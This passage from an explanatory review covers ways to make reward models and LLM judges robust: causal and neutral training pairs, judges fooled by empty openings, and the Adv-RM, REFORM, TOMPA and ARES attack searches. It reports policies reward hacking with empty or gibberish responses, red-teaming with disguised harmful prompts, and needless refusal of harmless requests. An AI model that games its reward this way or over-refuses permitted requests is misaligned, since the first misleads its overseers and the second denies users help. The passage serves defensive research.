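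To make causal pairs, a language model lists five qualities that matter for the question. It then rewrites the chosen response to make it worse in one of them, and the rewrite becomes the rejected response in a new pair. It also improves the original rejected response in one quality, and that rewrite becomes the chosen response in another pair. With five qualities, each original pair can give ten new ones. The model then uses a separate prompt to check whether each rewrite changed only the intended quality.

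In one published example, the user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The original answer explains that greenhouse gases trap heat in the atmosphere. The version with degraded accuracy keeps the table and most of the wording but says the gases "make the sky brighter". A reward model that relies on layout or length will give the two answers nearly the same score, so the pair carries a large weight in training.

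Causal pairs are not enough because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. For instance, a more complete answer is usually longer. In the earlier example, with weight a on quality and b on length, a rewrite that is one unit better and one unit longer cannot distinguish the three settings of the weights.

The neutral pairs resolve this by placing the same two responses under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so both have a quality of zero, and their scores differ by b alone. For a difference in score of d, the loss for a tie is

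loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

which is smallest at d = 0. It comes to 0.69, 0.95 and 1.55 for the settings with b = 0, 1.5 and 3, so training now favours the one that ignores length.

A real reward model has more freedom than one with two weights. It could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic but still reward it when the answer is relevant. Srivastava and colleagues describe the lesson similarly, saying that bullet points should earn credit only if the content is relevant. They also tried neutral pairs that keep the original question, where the language model rewrites the rejected response to match the content of the chosen one but keeps the rejected response's style. These ties gave the best results on transformed inputs, while ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Every type of tie they tried improved on causal pairs alone.

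For the main comparison, they trained reward models from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 60,000 original pairs plus the additions. They used ties under unrelated questions and their own reconstruction of reWordBench. These are the accuracies for the version that takes both responses as input and picks one:

| Training data | Held-out pairs from the original dataset | RewardBench | reWordBench |
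|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| With mismatched answers, as in RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| With causal and neutral pairs | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

There was no benefit on the held-out pairs, presumably because the misleading features still predict the label there. In the version that scores each response separately, the lead over mismatched answers on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0, and accuracy on difficult conversations was lower.

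Some of the improvement may come from knowledge passed on by the rewriting model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, because a pair with a planted error also shows the reward model which statement is true. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker rewriter of 27 billion parameters. Accuracy on RewardBench was 85.2%, still higher than with mismatched answers, but this rewriter is also much larger than the reward model.

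The reward model could also still be exploited when used to select responses. Srivastava and colleagues used it to choose among responses to harmful prompts and measured how often the chosen response was harmful. The rate rose from 32.2% with two candidates to 39.4% with 32, compared with a rise from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary reward model.

### Empty openings

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report another weakness, which they found when a training run failed. A language model judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and gave a reward of 1 if it judged that the response matched the reference. During training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Many were only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

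Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten empty responses, including a blank space and single punctuation marks, to judges on five sets of questions. On average, the judge from the failed run, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 66.8% of them. GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%, but the rate depended heavily on the response and the questions. GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 53.6% of a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space for 57.7% of a set of harder mathematics problems.

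The negative examples start from 20,000 questions in an existing training set of 160,000 graded answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a step-by-step solution to each question, and only the first sentence was kept and labelled incorrect. A typical negative contains only the statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average" of some donations. These are single labelled examples, not preference pairs, but they serve the same purpose as rejected responses. They include none of the ten test responses.

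A judge with 7 billion parameters trained on all 180,000 examples accepted 0.1% of the empty responses. The added negatives account for only part of this low rate. The untrained base model accepted 12.6%, but an earlier judge trained from it on the original 160,000 examples already accepted only 1.1%. The negatives helped most where that earlier judge was still weak. On one set of general questions, they cut the acceptance rate for "Thought process:" from 10.9% to 2.0%.

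The negative examples also did little harm to ordinary grading. The judge's agreement with human graders was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge therefore does not seem to have simply learned to reject short responses.

A simpler fix for some tasks is to remove the question from the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues did this, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty responses to the arithmetic problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On the general questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to grade such answers.

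### What the designer has to know

All of these recipes depend on what the designer knows in advance. Zhao and colleagues had already seen a policy use empty openings. They note that reasoning phrases can also come at the end of a response, such as claims that the work has been checked, but leave those to later research. Wu and colleagues had to decide which changes to a text do not affect its quality.

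Mismatched answers and Crome do not require a list of exploits, but each relies on another assumption. Mismatched answers balance only features that a response keeps whichever prompt it is paired with. Agreement with a user's mistaken belief depends on what the user said, so an answer borrowed from another prompt provides no evidence against it. Crome needs a correct account of what makes a response good. If the language model lists a confident tone among the qualities that matter, the causal pairs will teach the reward model to favour confidence.

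Longer lists of known exploits help only with the exploits they include. The test set in *HARVE* (2026), for example, has 1,203 matched pairs covering 13 patterns. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to anticipate every pattern, so they change the reward model's structure instead. They split its internal representation into two parts, calculate the score from only one, and train the other to contain nothing that predicts the label.

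### Marks left by the rewriting model

Rewriting adds its own risk, because a language model that changes one feature of a text tends to change others as well. *RATE* (2024), a study of how to measure what reward models respond to, demonstrates this with a feature that should be irrelevant, whether a text starts with a vowel. The test texts that started with a vowel also contained typing errors. One of them scored −7.6. When a language model rewrote it to start with a consonant, the model also corrected the errors, and the score rose to −5.6. When the model rewrote the text again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so the vowel itself had no effect.

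A reward model can learn to score responses by such side effects if they appear in its training data. If a language model writes all the rejected responses and none of the chosen ones, its habits predict the label perfectly. Crome partly avoids this because degraded rewrites lose and improved rewrites win, so habits common to both are of little use for predicting the label. Habits that appear only when the model is making a text worse still predict rejection.

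When prompted to make the global-warming answer less concise, the rewriter added a cheerful opening, "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!", and a claim that cleared land reflects more sunlight, directly after a sentence stating that it reflects less. The pair was meant to teach conciseness, but its responses also differ in tone and consistency, and the automatic check passed it.

*DynaCF* (2026) instead uses fixed editing rules to change surface features, with separate rules for mathematics and code so that the edits do not corrupt the content. It then adjusts the weight of each training pair according to how far the edits move the reward model's margin.

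*RATE* still uses a language model to rewrite answers, but it compares each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts carry the same marks left by rewriting. Srivastava and colleagues note that several rewrites of one answer could also serve as tied pairs. They did not make this their main method, partly because it is hard to ensure that a rewrite preserves the meaning.

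## How can a model be trained to find the reward model's mistakes?

Negative examples built from known weaknesses cover only the flaws that the designer can describe. Developers can instead train a language model to search for responses that a particular reward model overrates, without specifying the weakness beforehand.

The simplest method is to train an ordinary policy against the reward model for too long and collect its responses. Bukharin and colleagues tried this on three leading reward models, training for three times as many steps as it took to produce the best policy. Human judges confirmed only 18% to 24% of the resulting attacks. Many of the responses were still good, with small quirks such as excessive formatting.

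Good answers also score highly, so a search for the reward model's mistakes needs evidence besides the score that a response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM method gets this evidence from a second reward model. Two later methods don't use a second reward model. REFORM uses a policy trained to give bad answers, and TOMPA scrambles the text so that it has no meaning. All three take the prompts as given, whereas *ARES* (2026) also searches for prompts that expose failures.

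### Using a second reward model

Reward models trained on the same data can give very different scores to unfamiliar responses, because they generalise differently. If one scores a response high and another scores it low, at least one is wrong, and the response is probably unlike the training data.

Adv-RM trains an attack policy to produce such disagreements. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from the second one. The attack policy is a language model, initially Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

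attack reward = R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) is above a threshold

A response below the threshold gets a low reward regardless of its second score. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12, so a low R₂ affects the reward much more than a high R₁.

Suppose the prompt asks about the health benefits of exercise, the threshold is 1 and λ is 10. The table gives invented scores for three responses, along with the attack reward before the threshold applies. The λ = 1 column shows the effect of equal weights.

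| Response | R₁ | R₂ | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question several times | 3 | −2 | 5 | 23 |
| Good answer, somewhat overrated by R₁ | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −8 |
| Random characters | −4 | −6 | 2 | 56 |

The repeated question is the exploit, and its value is 3 − 10 × (−2) = 23. With equal weights, the good answer would have a slightly higher value than the exploit, and the attack policy would learn to write good answers. The larger λ prevents this, but it also gives the random characters the highest value. They aren't a useful exploit because R₁ already scores them low, and the threshold excludes them.

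Both parts of the formula proved necessary in an experiment that used a gold reward to determine which attacks had succeeded. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% without the unequal weights and to zero without the threshold.

### From exploit to training pair

Adv-RM then keeps only the responses on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly. The cut-off is a z-score (the number of standard deviations above the average) of 1.96, which only 2.5% of values in a normal distribution exceed. Suppose R₁ − R₂ averages 0.5 on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The repeated question has a gap of 5, so its z-score is 3 and it passes. In the gold-reward experiment, removing this filter lowered the success rate from 92.9% to 73.3%.

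Each remaining exploit becomes the rejected response in a new preference pair. The chosen response is an ordinary answer to the same prompt, from the fine-tuned model that serves as the starting policy. It only has to be better than the exploit.

The reward model usually ranks such pairs wrongly, so they strongly affect its training. Bukharin and colleagues add the new pairs to the original data and retrain the reward model from scratch. They can then attack the new reward model and repeat the process.

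The filter does not identify which of the two reward models is wrong. If a good answer correctly gets an R₁ of 3 but the second reward model wrongly gives it −2, the answer gets the same attack reward as the repeated question and passes the filter. The new pair would train the reward model to reject a good answer.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

To measure how often this happens, Bukharin and colleagues had other judges compare the two responses in each pair. Four people, who did not know which method had produced which response, judged 50 samples per method. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts. The models judged each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The table gives the share of Adv-RM attacks that each judge confirmed.

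| Reward model attacked | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores despite gibberish inside a long answer |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

For comparison, people confirmed only 13% to 20% of attacks made by replacing words with synonyms. These edits barely changed the meaning, so the new response was rarely clearly worse than the original.

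The exception in the table is Llama 405B's result for the second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues warn that adversarial responses may fool language model judges too, which would make the judges understate the attack's success. The human figure of 83% supports that explanation. The judge and the attacked reward model both belong to the Llama family, so the same responses may fool both, although the experiment did not test this. A developer who had relied on Llama 405B alone would have discarded most of the real exploits.

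Each reward model had its own flaw, and attacks on one rarely worked on another. Responses trained against Skywork-Gemma had a weak effect on other models, but attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. Exploits found in one reward model may therefore be of little use for repairing another.

### Training on the repaired reward model

Bukharin and colleagues tested the repaired reward models by training policies against them. Adv-RM only slightly raised the best quality reached during training, as measured by a gold reward. Its main benefit came later in the run, when the policies showed very little reward hacking and their responses did not grow much longer.

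"Adversarial Training of Reward Models" repeated the test with real human preferences, using reward models and policies with 8 billion parameters. With a reward model trained with Adv-RM, the policy kept improving over its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Training the reward model on Liu and colleagues' mismatched answers was a strong alternative, but policy training was much more stable with Adv-RM. The two methods can be combined.

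The best policy came from adding about 1,000 pairs with exploits, and adding more made the result worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the exploits because they were too similar to one another. Once an attack policy trained by reinforcement learning has found a response that earns a high reward, the training does little to make it vary its output.

Repeating the process helped up to the second round but added little afterwards. By then the same kind of attack no longer succeeded, according to DeepSeek-R1. Other kinds of exploit may still work, and Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that a policy could still exploit a reward model retrained on known exploits. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar contest to models that check reasoning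 step by step, because checkers trained on a fixed set of mistakes tend to miss newer and subtler ones.

Most of the extra compute goes to training the attack policy. Training an ordinary reward model takes 32 GPU hours and training the final policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM adds 192 hours for the attack policy and 32 for a new reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672 hours, three times the original 224.

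The benefit barely showed on RewardBench, where accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on difficult conversations and 1.3 on reasoning, but fell by 1.1 on ordinary chat and 0.3 on safety. RewardBench uses a fixed set of responses, few of which are likely to resemble what a policy writes after long training. A developer who compared the two reward models only on this benchmark would have little reason to make the repair.

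### Errors that both reward models share

Disagreement cannot reveal a mistake that both reward models make. To see why, split each score into the true quality q, an error s that both models share, and a separate error for each model:

R₁ = q + s + e₁

R₂ = q + s + e₂

The attack reward is then

R₁ − λR₂ = (1 − λ)(q + s) + e₁ − λe₂

With λ = 10, the first term is −9(q + s), so each point of shared error lowers the attack reward by nine points. Suppose a flattering answer has a quality of −2 and a shared error of 5, with no other errors. Both reward models score it 3, so its attack reward is 3 − 30 = −27, compared with 23 for the repeated question. The search therefore moves away from shared errors, even large ones.

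Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share errors, since they can all pick up the labellers' biases. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM may miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly. Adding more reward models helps only if at least one does not share the error. For known shared errors, hand-built pairs remain more useful because the designer decides their labels.

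Developers can also use disagreement between reward models without creating new pairs. They train several reward models and have the policy maximise the average score minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so a response loses reward when the models disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues included this method in their gold-reward experiment, and Adv-RM did at least as well. The penalty also misses errors that all the models share, since these raise the average without changing the standard deviation.

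### Steering the text towards a failure

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, which avoids the second reward model. REFORM looks for bad responses that score above the chosen response in a pair and good responses that score below the rejected one.

To find overrated bad responses, Pathmanathan and Huang first train a policy on the preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of response that labellers rejected. They then steer its text one token at a time. At each step they take the policy's five most likely next tokens and choose the token t that maximises

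r(x, text so far + t) + α · log π⁻(t | x, text so far)

Here π⁻ is the policy trained on reversed labels. The first term is the reward model's score for the unfinished response, and the second favours likely tokens, which keeps the text readable. Reward models normally score complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are approximate.

Suppose the method must choose between a correctly spelled word, which has probability 0.6 and would bring the score to 1.0, and a misspelling, which has probability 0.05 and would bring it to 2.5. With α = 0.5, the totals are 0.74 and 1.00, so the method chooses the misspelling. With α = 1, they are 0.49 and −0.50, so it chooses the correct spelling. With a small α, the method therefore finds text with higher scores, but the text is more likely to be odd.

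The method finds good responses that the reward model underrates by starting from a policy trained on the original labels and steering its outputs towards low scores. The printed formula for this case adds the log-probability to a quantity being minimised, which would favour unlikely tokens. The term's stated purpose is to keep the text readable, so it should be subtracted instead.

Pathmanathan and Huang apply the search only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that these pairs strongly influence training. A new version that the reward model ranks wrongly has much more weight in training than the original pair, which has almost none.

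Adding two new versions of each of these pairs enlarges the dataset by about 10%. For the Anthropic Helpful-Harmless dataset, the number of pairs rises from 42,537 to 46,790, whereas using mismatched answers raises it to 340,296. The researchers report that REFORM also made the reward model more robust than mismatched answers did.

### How well REFORM works

The main tests used reward models with 7 billion parameters and two datasets about harmful requests. A language model altered the test responses by making them wordier or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words. Pathmanathan and Huang measured how much each change lowered the reward model's accuracy, and REFORM reduced the drop on average. The version published a year later, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), adds a 14-billion-parameter model and reports an average improvement in robustness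 of 35% to 45%.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful-Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other dataset, BeaverTails. These losses were small because Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs together. When they instead continued training the existing model on only the new pairs, accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, close to guessing. A penalty on changes to the model's internal representation raised it only to 52.3%, so the new pairs evidently cannot replace the original data.

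REFORM's clearest advantage was in finding good responses that scored too low. Simpler methods, in which a language model rewrote responses at random or changed a named attribute, mostly failed at this. But those methods also found overrated bad responses, the kind a policy can exploit, and REFORM had no clear lead there. REFORM uncovered more of these failures when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable, so Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five.

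The method also assumes that the reversed policy's responses are worse than the chosen ones. Even when they are, the chosen response may still be harmful. In one published example, the prompt asks how to obtain someone's personal data illegally, and both responses in the original pair comply, with scores of 3.4 and 2.8. The steered response also complies but is full of misspellings, and it scores 6.0. Marking it as rejected would teach the reward model to prefer one harmful answer to another, but not to prefer refusing.

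Steering in the other direction can teach that lesson. In another example, the policy refuses to help with a cyberattack but uses odd capitalisation and spelling. The refusal scores −1.2, while the original rejected response, which describes how to carry out the attack, scores 2.1. A preference pair that ranks the refusal above the harmful response corrects an important error in the reward model.

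Pathmanathan and Huang used the repaired reward model to select the best of 16 responses and to train policies by reinforcement learning and DPO. A language model judged the resulting responses to be as safe as before the repair, or slightly safer. However, the reinforcement learning run used early stopping, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the repair delays reward hacking.

### High scores for text that is not language

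Adv-RM and REFORM both start from policies that write recognisable language. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a policy produces, and a fluent policy will almost never produce a long string of unrelated word fragments, even if the reward model would score it highly. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limitation with a method called Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA).

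A language model represents text as a sequence of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. TOMPA changes which token each number stands for. The attack policy writes an ordinary response, a fixed rule maps its tokens to different ones, and the reward model scores the resulting text. The policy receives that score as the reward for its original tokens, so it learns to write responses that become high-scoring gibberish after the mapping.

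Zhang and colleagues used two such rules. One takes the token numbers produced by a Qwen model and looks them up in a Llama model's vocabulary, where most stand for something else. The other shuffles the vocabulary randomly once before training begins. Both rules usually destroy the response's meaning, so no second reward model is needed to establish that the response is bad. The attack needs only the reward model's scores, not its parameters or gradients.

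They trained the attack policies on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens and no KL penalty. They then tested the policies on 100 other prompts, with eight responses to each. An attack counted as successful if its response scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The first reward model in the table had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

| Responses | Skywork-V2 Llama 8B: mean score | Successful attacks | Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B: mean score | Successful attacks |
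|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| TOMPA, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| TOMPA, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

One prompt was for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack policy's response was mostly repeated programming terms, such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored it 43.8, compared with 30.6 for GPT-5's story.

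The reward models overrate only particular patterns of gibberish, which the attack policy had to find by trial and error. Random tokens scored far below real answers. Responses with shuffled vocabulary also scored poorly before training, averaging −18.2 on the Llama reward model, and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5.

Some of these patterns get high scores only at full length. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses made with the other model's vocabulary into shorter pieces and scored them again with the Llama reward model. The average score was only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's 17.5, but jumped to over 30 at 2,048 tokens. Testing only short samples of this gibberish would not have revealed the reward model's flaw.

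Ordinary training might never lead a policy to such text, because the KL penalty discourages responses that the starting policy is unlikely to write, and long strings of gibberish are extremely unlikely. Suppose the starting policy gave each token of one 2,048-token response a probability of 0.37, which is high for gibberish. Each token would then add about one nat to the KL divergence, for a total of 2,048 nats if the trained policy always wrote that response. With β = 0.05, the penalty would be 102 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best attack beat GPT-5's average. The penalty would outweigh this gain for any β above about 0.013. A policy trained without the penalty would lack this protection, but it would still have to produce the gibberish by chance before training could reinforce it.

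Gibberish would be easy to turn into negative examples, because almost any coherent answer is better. Zhang and colleagues propose training reward models on these examples but leave the experiment to future work. The patterns in the gibberish varied with the token mapping and the reward model under attack, so preference pairs from one attack might not protect against another.

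## What do adversarial prompts add?

Adv-RM and TOMPA search for overrated responses to ordinary prompts. Other mistakes appear only when the prompt is hostile, because the better response is then often a kind that would be worse for an ordinary prompt. A full and specific answer is better than a refusal for most questions, but a refusal is better when a user asks for help with a crime. The reward model's score therefore has to depend on the purpose of the request.

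Suppose a reward model scores a full answer above a refusal by

margin = 3 (1 − 2p)

where p, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the reward model treats the request as harmful. For a question about the benefits of exercise, p might be 0.02, so the answer wins by 2.88. For a blunt request for help with fraud, p might be 0.95, so the refusal wins by 2.7. If the same request comes from a supposed fraud investigator who needs a realistic example, p might drop to 0.3, and the full answer wins by 1.2. Tests on ordinary questions and blunt requests would not reveal this error.

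*ARES* tested a Skywork reward model with 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. The model correctly ranked 98.0% of ordinary chat pairs and 99.0% of pairs with plainly dangerous requests, but only 78.7% of pairs in a subset with more complex adversarial instructions.

### Attacks written by people

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes an early attempt by Anthropic to collect hostile prompts on a large scale. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say something harmful. The workers made 38,961 attacks on models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters.

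After each message, the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances per message to catch a failure and produced a preference pair with the less harmful response as the chosen one. Anthropic trained reward models on these pairs and on separate comparisons of helpfulness. It then used the models for RLHF and for a form of best-of-n sampling that drew 16 responses and kept the two least harmful.

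The sampling method was the hardest to attack at every model size, though Ganguli and colleagues observed that it tended to avoid harm by giving evasive responses. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew. Showing the model examples of good conduct gave little protection, although this had worked well in earlier tests with fixed prompts. The researchers suggest that those prompts were less adversarial than attacks by a person who can adapt to the model's replies.

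The reward model could not learn to prefer refusing from the workers' pairs in which both responses helped with a harmful request, and some of REFORM's pairs had the same problem. The labels were also subjective, because Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful. When reviewers rated a sample of the attacks for success, their agreement with one another and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

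The attacks were less varied than you might expect from their number. About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of them, and some filled in the same template again and again. The researchers found no attacks on the models' ability to write code. Anthropic's staff also succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a tactic missing from the dataset.

### Building prompts from parts

*ARES* replaces the crowdworkers with a language model and tests the policy and its reward model together. It builds each prompt from four parts: a topic (the harmful subject), a persona (someone who might plausibly ask about it), a goal (the task requested) and a tactic (a way to make the request seem legitimate). In one published example, a forensics expert wants a realistic demonstration of fabricated video to show a jury. There are six categories of topic, ten of persona, eight of goal and twelve of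 tactic, which allows 5,760 combinations of categories. Each category contains several specific entries.

The attacking model has 8 billion parameters, and its developers altered it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. It writes the prompt, a harmful response that complies with it, and a safe response. A separate classifier then discards prompts that are not harmful.

The policy answers each remaining prompt, and a language model judge scores the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful). Meanwhile, the reward model scores the two prepared responses. Without them, a policy that refused the request would leave no harmful response on which to test the reward model. The results fall into three types of failure:

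| What fails | Policy's answer | Reward model's score for harmful content | What the failure helps to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | Safe | High | Reward model |
| Policy only | Harmful | Low | Policy |
| Both | Harmful | High | Both |

When only the reward model fails on an adversarial prompt, further training could teach the policy to comply. When only the policy fails, training it on the prompt should help, because the reward model already penalises the harmful answer. When both fail, the same training would make the policy worse.

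The search begins with 500 rounds in which every part has an equal chance of selection, and then favours parts that have exposed failures. After a successful attack, the weight of each contributing entry is multiplied by

1 + 0.2 · (judge's score / 5) + 0.2 · min( reward model's score / 40, 1 )

up to a maximum weight of 0.15, and the weights are rescaled to sum to one. If the judge's score is 5 and the reward model's is 20, the factor is 1.3, and a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.026 before rescaling. Prompts that fool both models therefore gain the most. The method also raises the weight of the entry's whole category, so that the search tries related entries as well as repeating the one that worked. When the researchers tried 0.3 in place of 0.2, the search was more likely to collapse onto a few entries.

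### Why the reward model comes first

*ARES* repairs the reward model before the policy. The researchers fine-tune the reward model on pairs it got wrong, with the harmful response as the rejected one. These pairs include the prepared responses and the policy's own harmful answers. They then train the policy with reinforcement learning on the prompts where it failed, using scores from the repaired reward model. Both stages also include general preference data and examples that discourage needless refusal.

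The order in which developers correct the reward model and train the policy matters most for prompts on which both models fail. Suppose the policy complies with a disguised request half the time, and the reward model scores compliance two points above refusal. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective complies about 98% of the time. If developers first correct the reward model so that refusal scores two points higher, training on the same prompt reduces compliance to about 2%. Adding adversarial prompts to the policy's training can therefore do harm if the reward model misjudges them. Correcting the reward model alone is not enough, because the policy keeps its old behaviour until it trains on the new scores.

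The closest experimental check is a run that repaired only the policy and kept the original reward model. After training on 3,000 successful attacks, the policy responded safely to 86% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, up from 75%, presumably because the original reward model already scored responses to many of the prompts correctly. Repairing both models raised the rate to 95% with 4,000 samples and to 91% with only 2,000, so the number of samples alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The experiment supports repairing both models, but it does not directly compare the two possible orders.

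### Results on a small policy

For the main comparison, the researchers applied the same two-stage repair using PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset of 10,800 preference pairs. The table shows the share of responses the judge rated completely safe, followed by needless refusals and accuracy on two ability tests.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety dataset | Attacks from *ARES* |
|---|---|---|---|
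| HarmBench, safe responses | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| StrongReject, safe responses | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safe responses | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The 4,000 generated samples produced a safer policy than the much larger general dataset, even on PKU-SafeRLHF's own prompts. Much of this advantage seems to come from the adaptive search. When the researchers instead selected prompt parts uniformly from the long list throughout, safety only matched the general dataset's result on HarmBench (0.88) and was below it on StrongReject (0.91).

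The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's complex adversarial instructions also rose, from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult conversations and reasoning fell by no more than 0.4 points.

The judge appears reliable for this purpose. Three security researchers checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. The whole process took about 13 hours on eight GPUs, including nine hours for the search.

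The policy had 1.7 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many as the attacking model. Larger policies with more safety training may have fewer obvious failures for a search to find, so the gains may not carry over to them. The method is also limited to single text messages, and the researchers did not design it to defend against attacks that append nonsensical strings to a request. A second round of attacks found far fewer failures, but it searched only the kinds of prompt the method already covers.

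A search also finds only failures that its judge recognises. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, note that most automated attackers train against judges of content safety. Such an attacker might learn only to elicit profanity, even if its judge can detect many other harms. Their attacker receives a written description of the failure to look for, and another language model writes the criteria for judging success. After training, the attacker also became better at eliciting failures it had not been trained to find, as measured by separate detectors.

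*ARES* has the same limitation because its judge checks for violations of a usage policy. A padded or flattering answer to a harmless question would not count as a failure, even if the reward model scored it highly.

### Safety and needless refusal

HarmBench contains only harmful requests, and the judge gives its safest rating to a complete refusal. A policy that refused everything would therefore score 1.00. To detect this, developers also need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest.

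Adversarial pairs can push a reward model towards favouring blanket refusal because the safe response is always the chosen one. In the earlier example, the reward model scored a full answer to the supposed fraud investigator 1.2 points above a refusal. Training could correct this by getting the model to recognise the request as harmful, which raises p, or by subtracting two points from every full answer. The subtraction would correct the ranking for the investigator and leave the exercise answer ahead by 0.88. But for a harmless question that merely sounds suspicious, with p = 0.2, the margin would fall from 1.8 to −0.2, so the refusal would score higher.

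Pairs that rank a helpful answer above a needless refusal discourage this second kind of repair. When *ARES* left out its examples against needless refusal, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 0.10 to 0.19. Safety on StrongReject also rose, from 0.97 to 0.99, so a developer who measured only safety would have preferred the worse mixture. When *ARES* left out the general preference data instead, wrong refusals rose to 0.14 and accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.56 to 0.51.

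The examples did not remove the problem entirely. The repaired reward model's accuracy in favouring an answer to a harmless lookalike prompt fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%.

However, greater safety does not always require the same increase in refusals. *ARES* also tested repairing only the policy with prompts from three earlier red-teaming methods. The resulting policies were less safe on HarmBench than the one trained on prompts from *ARES* (0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.86), but refused more harmless requests (0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.09).

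*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences between methods that train an attacker and a defender together. Its method, AdvGRPO, trains the defender on both harmful and harmless requests, rewarding it for resisting the harmful ones and giving useful answers to the harmless ones. The table compares versions of one 7-billion-parameter defender. WildJailbreak contains both disguised harmful requests and harmless lookalikes.

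| Defender | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | XSTest harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam, an earlier method | 16.8% | 41.1% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame, an earlier method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 81.2% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, attacker with 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
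| AdvGRPO, attacker with 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

AdvGame was the most resistant to attack overall but refused nearly a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. AdvGRPO with the larger attacker was equally safe on HarmBench and refused far fewer of the harmless XSTest requests. But on WildJailbreak, it refused 11.2% of the harmless requests, twice as many as AdvGame, and more attacks succeeded against it than against AdvGame. Which method seems overcautious therefore depends on the set of harmless requests.

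### Attacker and defender at scale

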